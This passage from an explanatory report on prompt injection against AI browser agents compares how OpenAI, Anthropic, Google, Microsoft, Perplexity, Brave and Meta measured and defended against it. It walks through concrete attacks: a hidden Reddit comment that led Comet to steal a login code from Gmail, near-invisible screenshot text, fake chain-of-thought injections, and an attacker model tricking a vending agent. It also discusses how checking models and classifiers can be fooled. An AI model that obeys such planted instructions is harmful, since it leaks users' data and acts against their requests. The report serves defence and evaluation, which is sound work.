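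This protects the password well, but an attacker who has hijacked the agent doesn't need the password, because the agent stays signed in for later tasks until the session expires or the user clears it. Notebookcheck complains that the cloud browser now has the signed-in sessions that make attacks on AI browsers dangerous. Someone might sign in to an accounting service on Monday to reconcile invoices, then send the agent to look for flights on Friday. If a travel page hijacked the agent, the accounting session could still be open.

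By default, the cloud browser asks the user before visiting a new website. Users can let ChatGPT make that decision instead, or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. Asking first could stop some thefts that require the agent to visit an unfamiliar address, but it does less when the attack stays on a site the user has already approved.

OpenAI also designed ChatGPT to ask for confirmation before actions that would be hard to undo or would commit the user to something, such as a payment. These requests replace much of the supervision that Watch Mode was supposed to provide. The cloud browser keeps working after the user closes their laptop, so nobody needs to be watching. The requests aren't obviously worse than Watch Mode, which Willison couldn't get to work in his test. Few people will watch an agent for an hour, so a well-timed question may get more of their attention. But ChatGPT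 only asks if it identifies the action as important.

OpenAI has added a feature called Auto-review, in which its most advanced models examine important actions involving connected tools before they happen. Site tools, which are functions that a website provides directly to ChatGPT in the desktop app, have a separate check. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* warns of "novel risks including data exfiltration and prompt injection" and explains that ChatGPT reviews each tool, and the information the tool would receive, before using it. ChatGPT also asks the user immediately before it shares sensitive information, even if the user has already approved the site.

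Under one of the rules for site tools, instructions from a website can't authorize ChatGPT to share information or take sensitive actions. That's the right rule, but to apply it, ChatGPT has to identify where an instruction came from. The forged user messages in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests exploited the difficulty of doing that. A second model reviewing the action might well catch what the first one missed, but it might also accept the same forgery, which is why Willison preferred restrictions that no AI system evaluates.

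OpenAI's warnings to users vary a lot from page to page. For the cloud browser, OpenAI names prompt injection and adds that its safeguards "do not eliminate every risk". On the built-in browser's page, it tells people to treat website content as untrusted but doesn't explain what an attacker could do with it. OpenAI's walkthrough *Using your computer and browser* suggests having ChatGPT fill out a form on a site where the user is already signed in, and has no warning about prompt injection, although the launch page for Atlas had one.

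It's also unclear how much Lockdown Mode covers. It disables agent mode and live browsing, but OpenAI's help page doesn't name the cloud browser, the built-in browser or the Chrome extension. OpenAI does say that the mode doesn't affect Codex's network access. A user who has turned on Lockdown Mode and installed the Codex extension may not know what they're protected from.

### Managing the risk or getting ahead of the protections

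On a charitable reading, OpenAI spent 2026 managing a risk it had openly disclosed. It never claimed to have solved prompt injection, and it gave people who couldn't accept the risk a way to avoid much of it. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* similarly calls the mode a "pragmatic concession". The cloud browser also fits this reading. OpenAI released it without sign-in, then added sign-in through a form that hides passwords from the model. This is an improvement for users who never thought to choose logged-out mode, because the cloud browser's agent can reach only the accounts they have signed in to for it, whereas the Atlas agent could by default use any account open in the browser.

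The less charitable reading is that access grew faster than protection, and the dates give it some support. Personal users could connect an agent to their everyday Chrome accounts before they could turn on Lockdown Mode. Within seven weeks, the cloud browser went from refusing all logins to keeping people signed in. OpenAI had written in December that an agent becomes "a higher-value target" as it helps users get more done. By that reasoning, an agent that can also use desktop apps and local files needs stronger protection than Atlas had.

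The agent got more protection, but most of it depends on a model's judgment or a user's attention. The firmest protection, Lockdown Mode, works largely by turning the agent off. That is sensible for someone with state secrets but not much use to an accountant who wants the agent to reconcile invoices. In March, OpenAI advised limiting an agent as a company would limit a customer service employee. Organizations can do some of this by restricting what an agent may do in each app, but a personal user can mostly just choose which websites it may visit.

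So the less charitable reading looks closer to the truth about the pace of OpenAI's releases, even though the company was fairly honest about the risk. Whether that pace was reckless depends on how often attacks on these agents succeed and how much harm they do. OpenAI's general safety page about prompt injection was also slightly out of date. In late November 2026, more than three months after Atlas closed, the page still included advice to stay safe by using logged-out mode in Atlas.

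## Attack rates published by Anthropic and OpenAI

The danger of using a browser agent depends largely on how often attacks on it succeed. OpenAI published no such rate for Atlas in 2025, though Anthropic published one for its own browser agent that November. Both companies released many more figures in 2026, and the rates fell substantially, though by how much depends a good deal on who wrote the attacks.

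### An admission with a number

Claude for Chrome is an extension that lets Anthropic's Claude models read pages, click and type in a user's browser. In November 2025, Anthropic opened it to everyone on its Max subscription plan and wrote that prompt injection was "far from a solved problem". The company reported that attacks on its new model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded 1.4% of the time with its latest safeguards. It described a rate of about 1% as a significant improvement that "still represents meaningful risk".

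For this test, Anthropic inserted hostile text into web pages that Claude would visit. An automated attacker tried and combined techniques already known to work, making 100 attempts in each web environment. Some models never reach the page with the attack, so Anthropic counted only the attacks that a model encountered. A smaller Claude model then judged whether each attack had worked. Anthropic wrote in its system card for Opus 4.5 that this grader almost never missed a successful attack but sometimes counted a failed one as successful, so the true success rate was probably a little lower.

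Most of the protection came from new safeguards in the software around the model, including classifiers that scanned web content for hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 without these safeguards, and 2.0% of the time against the older Sonnet 4 with them.

The 1.4% figure is the share of individual attacks that worked. The chance that an attacker would succeed at least once in 100 attempts could be much higher, but Anthropic didn't publish that figure for the browser.

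Like OpenAI, Anthropic admitted a weakness in a product it was promoting. It was more hopeful about the long run, aiming for agents that could do valuable work "without significant prompt injection risk", whereas OpenAI doubted in December that anyone would ever fully solve the problem. Anthropic's admission was more useful because it included a rate. An employer considering the extension could judge whether 14 successes in every thousand attacks was tolerable, while OpenAI's readers had only one example of an attack, which the updated Atlas agent caught.

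But an attack rate can also reassure people more than it should, because it only covers the attacks in the test. OpenAI's vaguer statement couldn't mislead people in that way.

### The same model against better attacks

In August 2026, Anthropic made the extension, now called Claude in Chrome, available on every paid plan. Anthropic reported in *Claude in Chrome is generally available* that none of the attacks in the original test succeeded against its newer models Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, even without extra safeguards. Because the test could no longer show improvement, the company replaced it with one that uses stronger attacks from professional red-teamers.

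Anthropic also ran the old Opus 4.5 on the harder test:

| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards | 8.0% | 17.6% |
| With the strongest safeguards of November 2025 | 1.4% | 16.7% |

In the harder test, the model with its safeguards failed about 12 times as often as Anthropic had reported nine months earlier. The safeguards' performance dropped more than the model's own. They had stopped more than four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded in the original test, but stopped only about a twentieth in the harder one.

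Anthropic had found better attacks in the meantime, and the model had not become weaker. A skilled criminal might have found some of those attacks in November, when users had only the 1.4% figure.

Two other changes complicate the comparison. Anthropic used extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before it acts, in the August test but not in the November one. Extended thinking can raise or lower the attack success rate. When an attacker had 200 attempts at getting Opus 4.5 to misuse a computer, the success rate was 28.6% without extended thinking and zero with it. But Opus 4.8, a later model, did worse in the browser with extended thinking. Anthropic also switched to a more capable grader and checked successful attacks by hand. These changes to grading should have lowered the measured rate by removing false alarms, so they can't explain the increase. Stronger attacks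 are the most likely reason for most of the gap.

Something similar seems to have happened in Anthropic's tests of computer use, where the model operates ordinary programs through the screen. After Opus 4.5 with extended thinking resisted every attack, Anthropic wrote that it would develop stronger ones. In February 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat reported the results for its successor, Opus 4.6. A single attack worked 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The stronger attacks Anthropic had promised are a simpler explanation for the increase than a less resistant model, though Opus 4.6 may have been one.

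Anthropic's newer models did far better on the harder browser test. Opus 5 failed 3.8% of the time without safeguards. With the full set of safeguards, no attack succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5. Against Fable 5, 0.3% of attacks succeeded, all in scenarios where Anthropic judged the possible harm to be low.

The full set has two main parts. Probes scan the pages and emails that Claude reads and warn it about suspicious content. A classifier then compares each action Claude is about to take with what the user asked for, and blocks the action if they don't match. Unless the user switches the feature off, the classifier can also approve actions that the user previously had to approve. The extension resisted attacks better in August, but it also depended more on that resistance because a person was less likely to check its actions.

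### What an attacker gains by trying again

Real attackers don't have to stop after one failure. The security company Gray Swan, which runs public contests to attack AI agents, measured how much persistence helps. It selected attacks that had worked on several models and estimated how often an attacker would succeed within one, ten and 100 attempts. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, listed the results for five models, all with extended thinking:

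| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 72.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 92.0% |

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* emphasized how often attacks succeeded against even the best of these models. Gray Swan had picked very strong attacks, so 4.7% isn't the failure rate for an average hostile web page. The figure may also include attacks that weren't indirect. Anthropic published one chart for indirect attacks and another that added direct injections and jailbreaks, and The Decoder doesn't specify which one it used.

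If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

1 − 0.953<sup>*k*</sup>.

The formula predicts success rates of 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The measured rates were lower, at 33.6% and 63%, but repeated attempts still helped the attacker a great deal.

The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose each attempt has a 7.5% chance of working in 63% of the scenarios and no chance in the other 37%. On average, a single attempt then works 0.63 × 7.5% = 4.7% of the time. Within ten attempts, the attacker succeeds in 0.63 × (1 − 0.925<sup>10</sup>) = 34% of all scenarios. After 100 attempts, the attacker has succeeded in nearly every vulnerable scenario, and the rate levels off at 63%.

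This made-up example closely matches all three published figures. Real scenarios probably don't divide so neatly into two groups. Many attacks also resemble each other, so if one fails, similar ones probably will too. Either way, an attacker who has failed 50 times is more likely to be facing a scenario that resists attack, so the next attempt is less likely to succeed than the first was.

The system card for Claude Opus 5 shows the same clustering of successful attacks. Anthropic tested 129 browser scenarios with ten attempts at each, and 3.7% of attempts succeeded when the model had no safeguards. If those successes had been independent, they would have been spread across about 40 scenarios, but they occurred in only 11, where more than 40% of attempts worked. The 3.7% average therefore doesn't describe any user's risk very well, since most users would have been safe from these particular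 attacks and a few would have been at high risk. An attacker who can practice on the same product can look for the tasks where attacks often work.

Willison concluded from the Gray Swan results that developers should keep designing applications on the assumption that a motivated attacker will find a way to trick the model.

The table also gives some idea of the attack rate that OpenAI left out of its statements, because GPT-5.1 was one of OpenAI's models at the time. But Gray Swan's figures don't account for the confirmations and other protections that OpenAI built into Atlas, so the browser may have resisted attacks better than the model alone.

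### GPT-Red

OpenAI began to publish more informative attack rates in the summer of 2026, after training a much stronger attacker. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes this attacker, a model that writes prompt injections, watches how its target responds and tries again. This continues the approach OpenAI announced in December, but the training used about as much computing power as some of the company's largest runs of this kind.

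GPT-Red learned by playing against several other models. In each round, OpenAI gave it control of something an outsider could realistically control, such as the body of an email, a banner on a web page or part of a file. GPT-Red earned a reward if its text made the defending model carry out the attack. The defending model earned a reward for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so it couldn't do well just by refusing to work. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks.

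GPT-Red also did well in situations it hadn't trained on. OpenAI tested it in a copy of the arena from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study of a public contest with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes. GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. In November, Anthropic had written that human researchers consistently did better than automated systems at finding creative attacks. Humans may still be more creative, but they no longer seem to find more weaknesses.

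In one test, OpenAI used GPT-Red to attack Vendy, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red first practiced on a simulation, then got the real Vendy to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red and reported that this didn't reduce the model's ordinary abilities or make it refuse more legitimate requests.

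### OpenAI's rates for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three GPT-5.6 models, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. Indirect attacks, which matter more to someone whose agent reads their email, succeeded about 75 times as often against Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI updated its system card on 3 August with average success rates for indirect attacks of 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against the cheaper Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the cheapest.

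The 0.05% is an average, and some attacks work more often. An early version of GPT-Red discovered what OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought" attacks, which imitate a model's own reasoning. They worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. They still work on Sol at a rate that OpenAI gives only as below 10%, which could be a hundred times the average or more. The attacks probably benefit from the confusion about roles that Ye and colleagues found.

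Before August, OpenAI's system cards mainly covered attacks the company already knew about. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* criticized the April card for GPT-5.5 for testing only known attacks on connectors, which link a model to services such as email. The first version of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, used that test again and gave Sol a perfect score of 1.000. Sol scored 0.910 on stronger versions of the attacks, aimed at web search and other tools. These scores show a lot of progress from GPT-5.1, which scored 0.649 and 0.423 on the two tests, but a perfect score on known attacks reveals little about new ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that a version of Sol released in ChatGPT in August also got a perfect score on connectors.

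By September, OpenAI had retired both tests because recent models did too well on them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead reports how models did against GPT-Red. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 99.79% of indirect ones. Sol had resisted 96.23% of the indirect attacks, so the failure rate fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

OpenAI also had Gray Swan test Astra with 1,810 attacks from its contests, in scenarios that involved coding, computer use and other tools. An attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for Sol. This roughly threefold reduction is large but smaller than the one in the single-attempt test, though the two rates wouldn't necessarily fall at the same pace. Astra may have learned to resist GPT-Red, whose approach OpenAI used to train it, better than it learned to resist other attackers, which would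 help explain the difference. The Gray Swan result is probably the better guide to how well Astra would resist a determined outsider.

OpenAI calls Astra its "most robust model to prompt injection to date", which is not a claim that the problem is solved. It describes the results on direct attacks as "saturated", meaning the test has become too easy to be of much use. In July, the company wrote that it was still finding new threats that could break existing models as it scaled up GPT-Red's training. OpenAI doesn't withdraw its December forecast in the announcement of GPT-Red or in the card's discussion of prompt injection. The change in 2026 was that people could see numbers alongside the forecast.

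### Why the rates can't be ranked

It's tempting to put all these figures in order and pick the safest model. But they answer different questions:

| Result | Source of the attacks | What the percentage counts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, 1.4% | An automated attacker using known techniques | Attacks that worked, out of those the model encountered |
| Opus 5 with full safeguards, 0% | Professional red-teamers | Attempts that worked, with ten in each of 129 browser scenarios |
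| GPT-6 Astra, 0.21% | GPT-Red | Indirect attacks that worked, averaged over attempts |
| Opus 5 without safeguards, 2.0% | 1,130 attacks from Gray Swan's contests | Chance of at least one success within 15 attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra with safeguards, 8.5% | 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's contests | Chance of at least one success within 15 attempts |

The last two rows don't establish that Opus 5 is four times as hard to attack as Astra, because Anthropic and OpenAI used different selections of Gray Swan's attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both companies' results, and its attack rate within 15 attempts was 20.0% in Anthropic's and 27.0% in OpenAI's. OpenAI's selection may therefore have been harder to resist, although the setup may have differed in other ways.

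Comparisons within one selection are more reliable. When Anthropic compared the models in July, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts ten times as often against Sol as against Opus 5. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and reached its competitors' models through their public services, which may have had some, so the setup didn't obviously favor Claude. The result is good evidence that Anthropic was well ahead then, but it doesn't show how Opus 5 compares with Astra, which came out in September.

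Models from the same company can rank differently on different tests. Luna looked slightly safer than Sol on OpenAI's own indirect prompt injection test, but Gray Swan's attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 43.9% of the time against Luna and 20.0% against Sol. The reversal is sharper in Anthropic's results. Mythos 5 did better than Sonnet 5 on Gray Swan's attacks, failing 2.6% of the time compared with 5.9%, but in the browser without safeguards it failed 29.7% of the time, compared with 0.93% for Sonnet 5.

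Another of OpenAI's tests gives a very different impression of Sol. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task and access to a simulated message board, where posts encouraged them to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol followed these instructions 52% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behavior. It classifies the test as one of unintended communication between agents, but the user of a hijacked agent wouldn't care much whether another agent or a person wrote the hostile post.

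Sol failed 0.05%, 3.77%, 20%, 27% or 52% of the time, depending on the test. A failure rate is most useful for comparing versions of a model on the same test, but even that comparison stops being useful once developers have trained their models to pass the test.

### Whether Opus 5 solved the problem for browsers

The attack rate of zero in Anthropic's July system card led The Decoder to publish an optimistic headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The article contrasts the result with OpenAI's admission in December and explains that the rate is zero only with Auto Mode, the combination of probes and the action classifier that Anthropic offers in products such as Claude Cowork. Schneier (2026) chose a more modest title, *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

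The Decoder's suggestion has serious support. Anthropic kept the 129 scenarios out of training and chose them so that the model would always see the attack. A program inside each scenario checked whether the attack had worked, which leaves less room for grading errors. Auto Mode also protected models that were easy to hijack. Even if an attacker deceived Opus 4.8, the safeguards nearly always prevented harm. Attacks on the model with extended thinking succeeded 31.5% of the time without Auto Mode, but only 0.08% of the time (about one attempt in 1,290) with it.

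The true rate could still be above zero, even with no successes in 129 scenarios. If attackers could break 2.3% of all similar scenarios, a random sample of 129 would have about a 5% chance of containing none of them. That calculation also applies only to attacks like the ones Anthropic used. Without safeguards, Opus 5 had a perfect record on the company's original browser test but failed 3.8% of the time on the harder one. Its perfect record with safeguards could also end on a harder test.

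Anthropic describes its tests as adaptive and says the red-teamers refine their attacks by interacting with the model. It doesn't say whether they could also study the probes and the classifier, so it's unclear whether they could adapt their attacks to Auto Mode, as Nasr and colleagues did with the defenses they broke.

Anthropic argues that the two layers fail independently because one examines inputs and the other outputs. If each missed 5% of attacks and their failures were independent, only 0.25% would get past both. But having to defeat two layers doesn't make their failures independent. An email that reads like routine business might get past the probes and also make the resulting payment look like something the user wanted. The classifier probably also helps little against biased recommendations.

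Opus 5 did less well outside the browser. With the probes on, Gray Swan's automated attacker still succeeded in four of 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each, and in one of 14 computer-use scenarios. At most 0.43% of individual attempts worked, but a persistent attacker needs only one success. Anthropic didn't report results for these tests with the action classifier, which might have stopped the remaining attacks.

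Outside researchers also kept finding successful attacks during 2026, including those on Claude for Chrome and six AI browsers that Constantin and The Next Web reported.

When Anthropic reported its best results in August, it called prompt injection "a moving target" and didn't claim to have solved it. It wrote that its approach "defends against current attacks", so it would have to keep up as attackers' methods changed. This describes the evidence better than The Decoder's headline. By the statistical standard, under which the problem is solved once the attack rate is acceptably low, Anthropic may have come close for the attacks it knows about. It hasn't offered a guarantee, and a system made of a model, probes and a classifier can't easily provide one.

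Willison had also become more positive by July. He described a public challenge in which people emailed an agent running on Opus 4.6 to try to make it reveal a secret, and none of the 6,000 attempts succeeded. He took this as a sign that the AI companies' training was making attacks much harder, although in November he had doubted that training was the way forward. The same model had done badly in Anthropic's computer-use tests, so its success with email might not carry over to other tasks. Willison still wouldn't recommend using an agent in any production system where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

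## How Google, Microsoft, Perplexity, Brave and Meta described the problem

Like OpenAI and Anthropic, other companies built agents that they knew attackers could hijack. In July 2025, three months before Atlas launched, Microsoft called prompt injection an inherent risk of language models, and by early December Brave, Meta and Google had described it in similar terms. The companies differed more in what they released and in how they limited the damage a hijacked agent could do.

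### Google's checks on the agent in Chrome

On 8 December 2025, two weeks before OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved, Google explained how it would protect an agent in its Chrome browser. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) calls indirect prompt injection an "open challenge" and the main new threat to every browser with an agent. Parker considers the model that plans the agent's actions "inherently vulnerable" because it has to read web pages, but doesn't predict whether the problem will ever be solved.

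Google trains the planning model to resist attacks, as OpenAI does, but it also has a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, check each action before the browser carries it out. The critic receives only metadata about the proposed action, not the web page, and evaluates whether the action serves the user's stated goal. If the critic rejects an action, it sends the planner the reason, and the planner tries another action. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

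In the unread-email example, the attacker's message leads the planner to try to forward tax documents. The critic would see that the user asked for a summary and that the planner proposed sending an email, and it should refuse. The message's wording wouldn't matter, because the critic wouldn't see it. If the user had made the broader request to answer the overnight email, the critic would face a harder decision, with less information than the planner had.

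Parker claims only that a web page can't poison the critic directly. An attacker who has fooled the planner may still influence the proposal the critic reads. Brave, a rival browser company that uses a similar checker, warns that a page could manipulate the agent's output to attack the checking model.

Google's other main safeguard, Agent Origin Sets, limits which origins (roughly, site addresses) the agent can reach. Browsers normally keep sites apart, so code on a recipe blog can't read a bank account open in another tab. An agent can undo that separation because it reads the blog and can also open the bank's site.

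For each task, a gating function decides which sites are relevant. The agent may read all of these sites but click and type on only some. If a user wants to buy the ingredients for a recipe, for example, the agent could only read the recipe blog, but could also click and type on the grocery shop's site. If a comment under the recipe told the agent to open the user's bank, the gating function would have no basis for judging the bank relevant, because it hasn't read the comment. Chrome can also hide parts of a page that come from unrelated sites, such as advertisements, so the model never reads any instructions in them.

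The browser can enforce these limits even if an attacker has completely fooled the planner. But a variant of the critic decides whether to add a new site, and it is a model that can make mistakes. The limits also do little against an attack that stays on one site, such as stealing the tax documents by email. Google's first version tracked only the writable sites.

Some of Google's other rules don't depend on a model's judgment. When the model writes a web address itself, Chrome allows it only if it is a known public one, similar to the Safe Url check that OpenAI explained the following month. Chrome also asks the user before the agent visits certain sensitive sites, such as banks, which it identifies from a fixed list. An attacker who hijacks the model can't change the list, so this rule avoids mbgsec's objection to Watch Mode. Parker promises less for purchases and messages, saying that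 the agent "will try to pause" and get permission.

Google published all this seven weeks before it launched the agent, called auto browse. SiliconANGLE's *Google lets the browser take control with major updates to Gemini* (2026) dates the launch to 28 January, as a preview for paying subscribers. On the launch page, *The new era of browsing*, Google suggested using the agent to collect tax documents and check whether bills were paid, and said it could sign in with saved passwords if the user allowed it. The page mentioned "new types of online threats" but didn't name prompt injection.

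By the following summer, Google sounded more confident. In *Future Mode Part 2*, a pitch to businesses, Berschadski (2026) writes that the critic "vetoes the action instantly" if an attack tries to hijack the agent, and that Google tests Chrome automatically to make sure its defenses are "ironclad". The architecture had changed little since December, and Berschadski gives no attack success rate to justify the change in tone.

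### Microsoft's plan for the attacks that get through

In July, Microsoft (2025) described its approach in terms that OpenAI would largely repeat. Microsoft attributed the "inherent risk" to the fact that language models generate text probabilistically and accept instructions in flexible, ordinary language. It divided defenses into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. Microsoft prefers guarantees but wrote that detecting injections deterministically is "still an open research challenge".

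Spotlighting, one of Microsoft's probabilistic defenses, marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request. The software can put a randomized marker before and after the text, insert a special character between words, or encode the text in a scheme the model can decode, such as base64. In each case, the developer also tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text. The marking is a clearer signal than an ordinary label, but the model still has to follow that instruction. Microsoft also uses a classifier, Prompt Shields, to detect known kinds of attack.

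Microsoft assumes that some injections will get past its defenses. It wrote that its approach "does not rely on our ability to block all prompt injections" and that it designs its systems so that a successful injection doesn't harm the customer. For example, after Johann Rehberger reported that an attacker could leak a user's data through an image's web address, Microsoft blocked that route altogether, then looked for similar ones. Its Copilot assistant can draft an email in Outlook, but an attacker who fully controlled the draft would still need the user to send it.

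This protection covers only the harmful consequences on Microsoft's list. The company regards a prompt injection as a vulnerability only if it affects security, so one that merely slanted a product recommendation might not count.

Microsoft was also working on a more general guarantee with FIDES, a research system that uses information-flow control. In this long-established technique, software tracks where data came from and restricts what it can influence. Microsoft presented this as a foundation for future defenses.

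Microsoft's warning to Windows users was more alarming. In October 2025, the company described a setting that lets AI agents work with a computer's apps and files. Its *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) warns that malicious content in a document or an app's interface could override an agent's instructions and lead it to leak data or install malware. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft has issued an urgent warning to Windows 11 users*, an earlier version told people to "only enable this feature if you understand the security implications". The softer December version recommends that people read the information and understand those implications.

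Microsoft restricted its Windows agent feature more tightly than OpenAI restricted Atlas. It offered the feature only to people who test early versions of Windows, and the setting was off by default. Only an administrator could turn it on, which enabled it for everyone who used the computer. Each agent worked in its own account, separate from the user's, but could still get access to six common folders, including Documents and Downloads. By December, newer test versions asked the user before granting that access.

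In an undated guide for organizations, Microsoft recommends "assuming indirect prompt injection is inevitable" and designing systems to contain it. OpenAI told developers something similar in March 2026.

### Perplexity and the flaws in Comet

Perplexity, an AI search company, released its Comet browser in July 2025 to subscribers paying $200 a month and made it free for everyone on 2 October, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Comet's assistant could act in users' signed-in accounts three months before OpenAI's Atlas could.

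Perplexity knew about the danger of prompt injection before it launched Comet because it had hired the security company Trail of Bits to look for it. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) reports four prompt injection techniques that could extract private information from a user's Gmail. The audit reflects well on Perplexity, but the public didn't learn of it until February 2026, seven months after the launch.

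Others found similar weaknesses in the meantime. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, published by Brave in August 2025, describe an attack that began with a comment on Reddit. The attacker hid instructions behind a spoiler tag, and the user only had to ask Comet to summarize the page. Comet then did the following:

- opened the user's Perplexity account page and copied their email address
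- requested a one-time login code for that account
- opened Gmail, where the user was already signed in, and read the code
- posted the address and the code as a reply to the Reddit comment

The attacker could then take over the account. Google designed its origin limits to prevent an agent from moving between unrelated sites like this, since summarizing a Reddit page gives the agent no reason to open Gmail.

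Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 25 July, and Perplexity had a first fix two days later, which turned out to be incomplete. By 13 August the flaw seemed to be gone. Perplexity's head of communications said it was fixed, PPC Land reports, but Chaikin and Sahib added after publication that further tests had found it only partly fixed. In October, they got instructions into Comet by another route, which they describe in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*. They wrote the instructions in faint blue on a yellow background, which people can hardly see, and Comet read them when the user took a screenshot and asked about it.

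Perplexity responded unevenly to other reports. The security company LayerX found that a link with commands in its address could make Comet leak email and calendar data. Perplexity allegedly answered that it saw "no security impact". After another company reported a flaw in October, Perplexity reassessed the flaw and raised its classification, according to ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025).

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of AI agents on the market, gave Comet its highest rating for autonomy and found no published safety evaluations of it. It noted that ChatGPT's agent asked for approval before sensitive operations, while Comet kept going once a user had started it. The index also found no documented outside testing, though Trail of Bits had done some and published its account only that month.

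Perplexity's most visible safeguard has been detection. The Decoder describes BrowseSafe, Perplexity's system for spotting malicious instructions in web pages fast enough to use while browsing, and quotes the company calling agents' access to signed-in accounts an "unexplored attack surface". In October 2026, researchers from Perplexity and two universities published a much larger test. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 32,187 injections that a browser agent had encountered on real websites over the previous year.

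They tried some of these injections on seven models. Left unchanged, the injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4% of tasks, which fits the earlier evidence that most hostile text on the web is crude. An automated attacker that could revise them, with up to 64 attempts per task, succeeded on 31% of tasks against the most resistant model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and on 95% against the least resistant. They tested the models in a simulated setting, so these aren't attack rates for Comet, but the results make it hard to regard the problem as solved.

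Models also sometimes followed injections that they could identify as attacks when asked to look for them. This supports using a separate model, one that isn't working on the user's task, to check for injections.

### Brave's case that the weakness is systemic

Chaikin and Sahib published their October findings on the day Atlas launched. Besides Comet, they had tested a browser called Fellou, where the attack worked if the user only asked the browser to visit the attacker's site, without requesting a summary. They held back details of a third browser, Opera Neon, at its maker's request.

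They attributed all the attacks to browsers mixing the user's trusted request with untrusted text from the page and then letting the model take powerful actions. They called this a "systemic challenge" for AI browsers and concluded that letting an agent browse would remain "inherently dangerous" until safety improved across the whole category. They called the problem hard but didn't claim it was unsolvable, and said Brave was exploring long-term ideas.

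Brave had a commercial interest in this argument because it makes a competing browser. At the end of the same post, it promised a plan for bringing agents "more securely" to its more than 100 million users. Readers who thought other AI browsers were unsafe might well have preferred to wait for Brave's agents.

The evidence doesn't depend on Brave's motives. Trail of Bits was working for Perplexity when it extracted data from Gmail, and Google, another competitor, agreed that indirect injection threatens every browser with an agent. A few flaws in small companies' browsers couldn't establish a systemic weakness on their own, but they make a good case for one when combined with what the larger companies said about their models. Willison was skeptical of browser agents partly because such attacks were easy to demonstrate, though he noted that Brave didn't make clear whether the companies had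 fixed the October flaws.

Brave then released its own agent. Privacy Guides' *Brave adds experimental agentic AI browsing feature* (2025) reported the release on 12 December. Brave repeated in its announcement that agents in browsers are "inherently dangerous". The agent was at first available only in Nightly, Brave's test version. By May 2026, Brave had extended early testing to its regular releases, but users still had to turn the agent on in a settings page for experimental features.

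Brave's main safeguard is a separate browser profile. The agent starts there without the user's cookies or logins, much as Atlas's agent did in logged-out mode. Atlas users had to choose that mode, whereas Brave's agent can't work in the ordinary profile.

Brave worried that people would learn to ignore frequent warnings, so it decided against asking for permission on each site, which OpenAI's cloud browser later did by default. Brave's agent asks when the checking model flags an action as not matching the user's request. This means fewer interruptions, but the user may not get a warning if an attack makes the checking model miss a mismatch.

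In Sahib's *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, Brave's head of security says OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in Atlas. In August, Brave had recommended confirmations for sensitive actions and a clear separation between agentic and ordinary browsing, and Atlas has somewhat similar features. But the agent OpenAI released in July already asked for confirmations, so Brave's recommendations don't explain all of the overlap.

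### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta used the bluntest wording of the larger companies. Its *Agents Rule of Two*, published on 31 October 2025, calls prompt injection "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs" (large language models). Meta offered developers a rule for designing agents rather than a product. The rule applies "until robustness research allows us to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection".

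Under the rule, an agent working without supervision may have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

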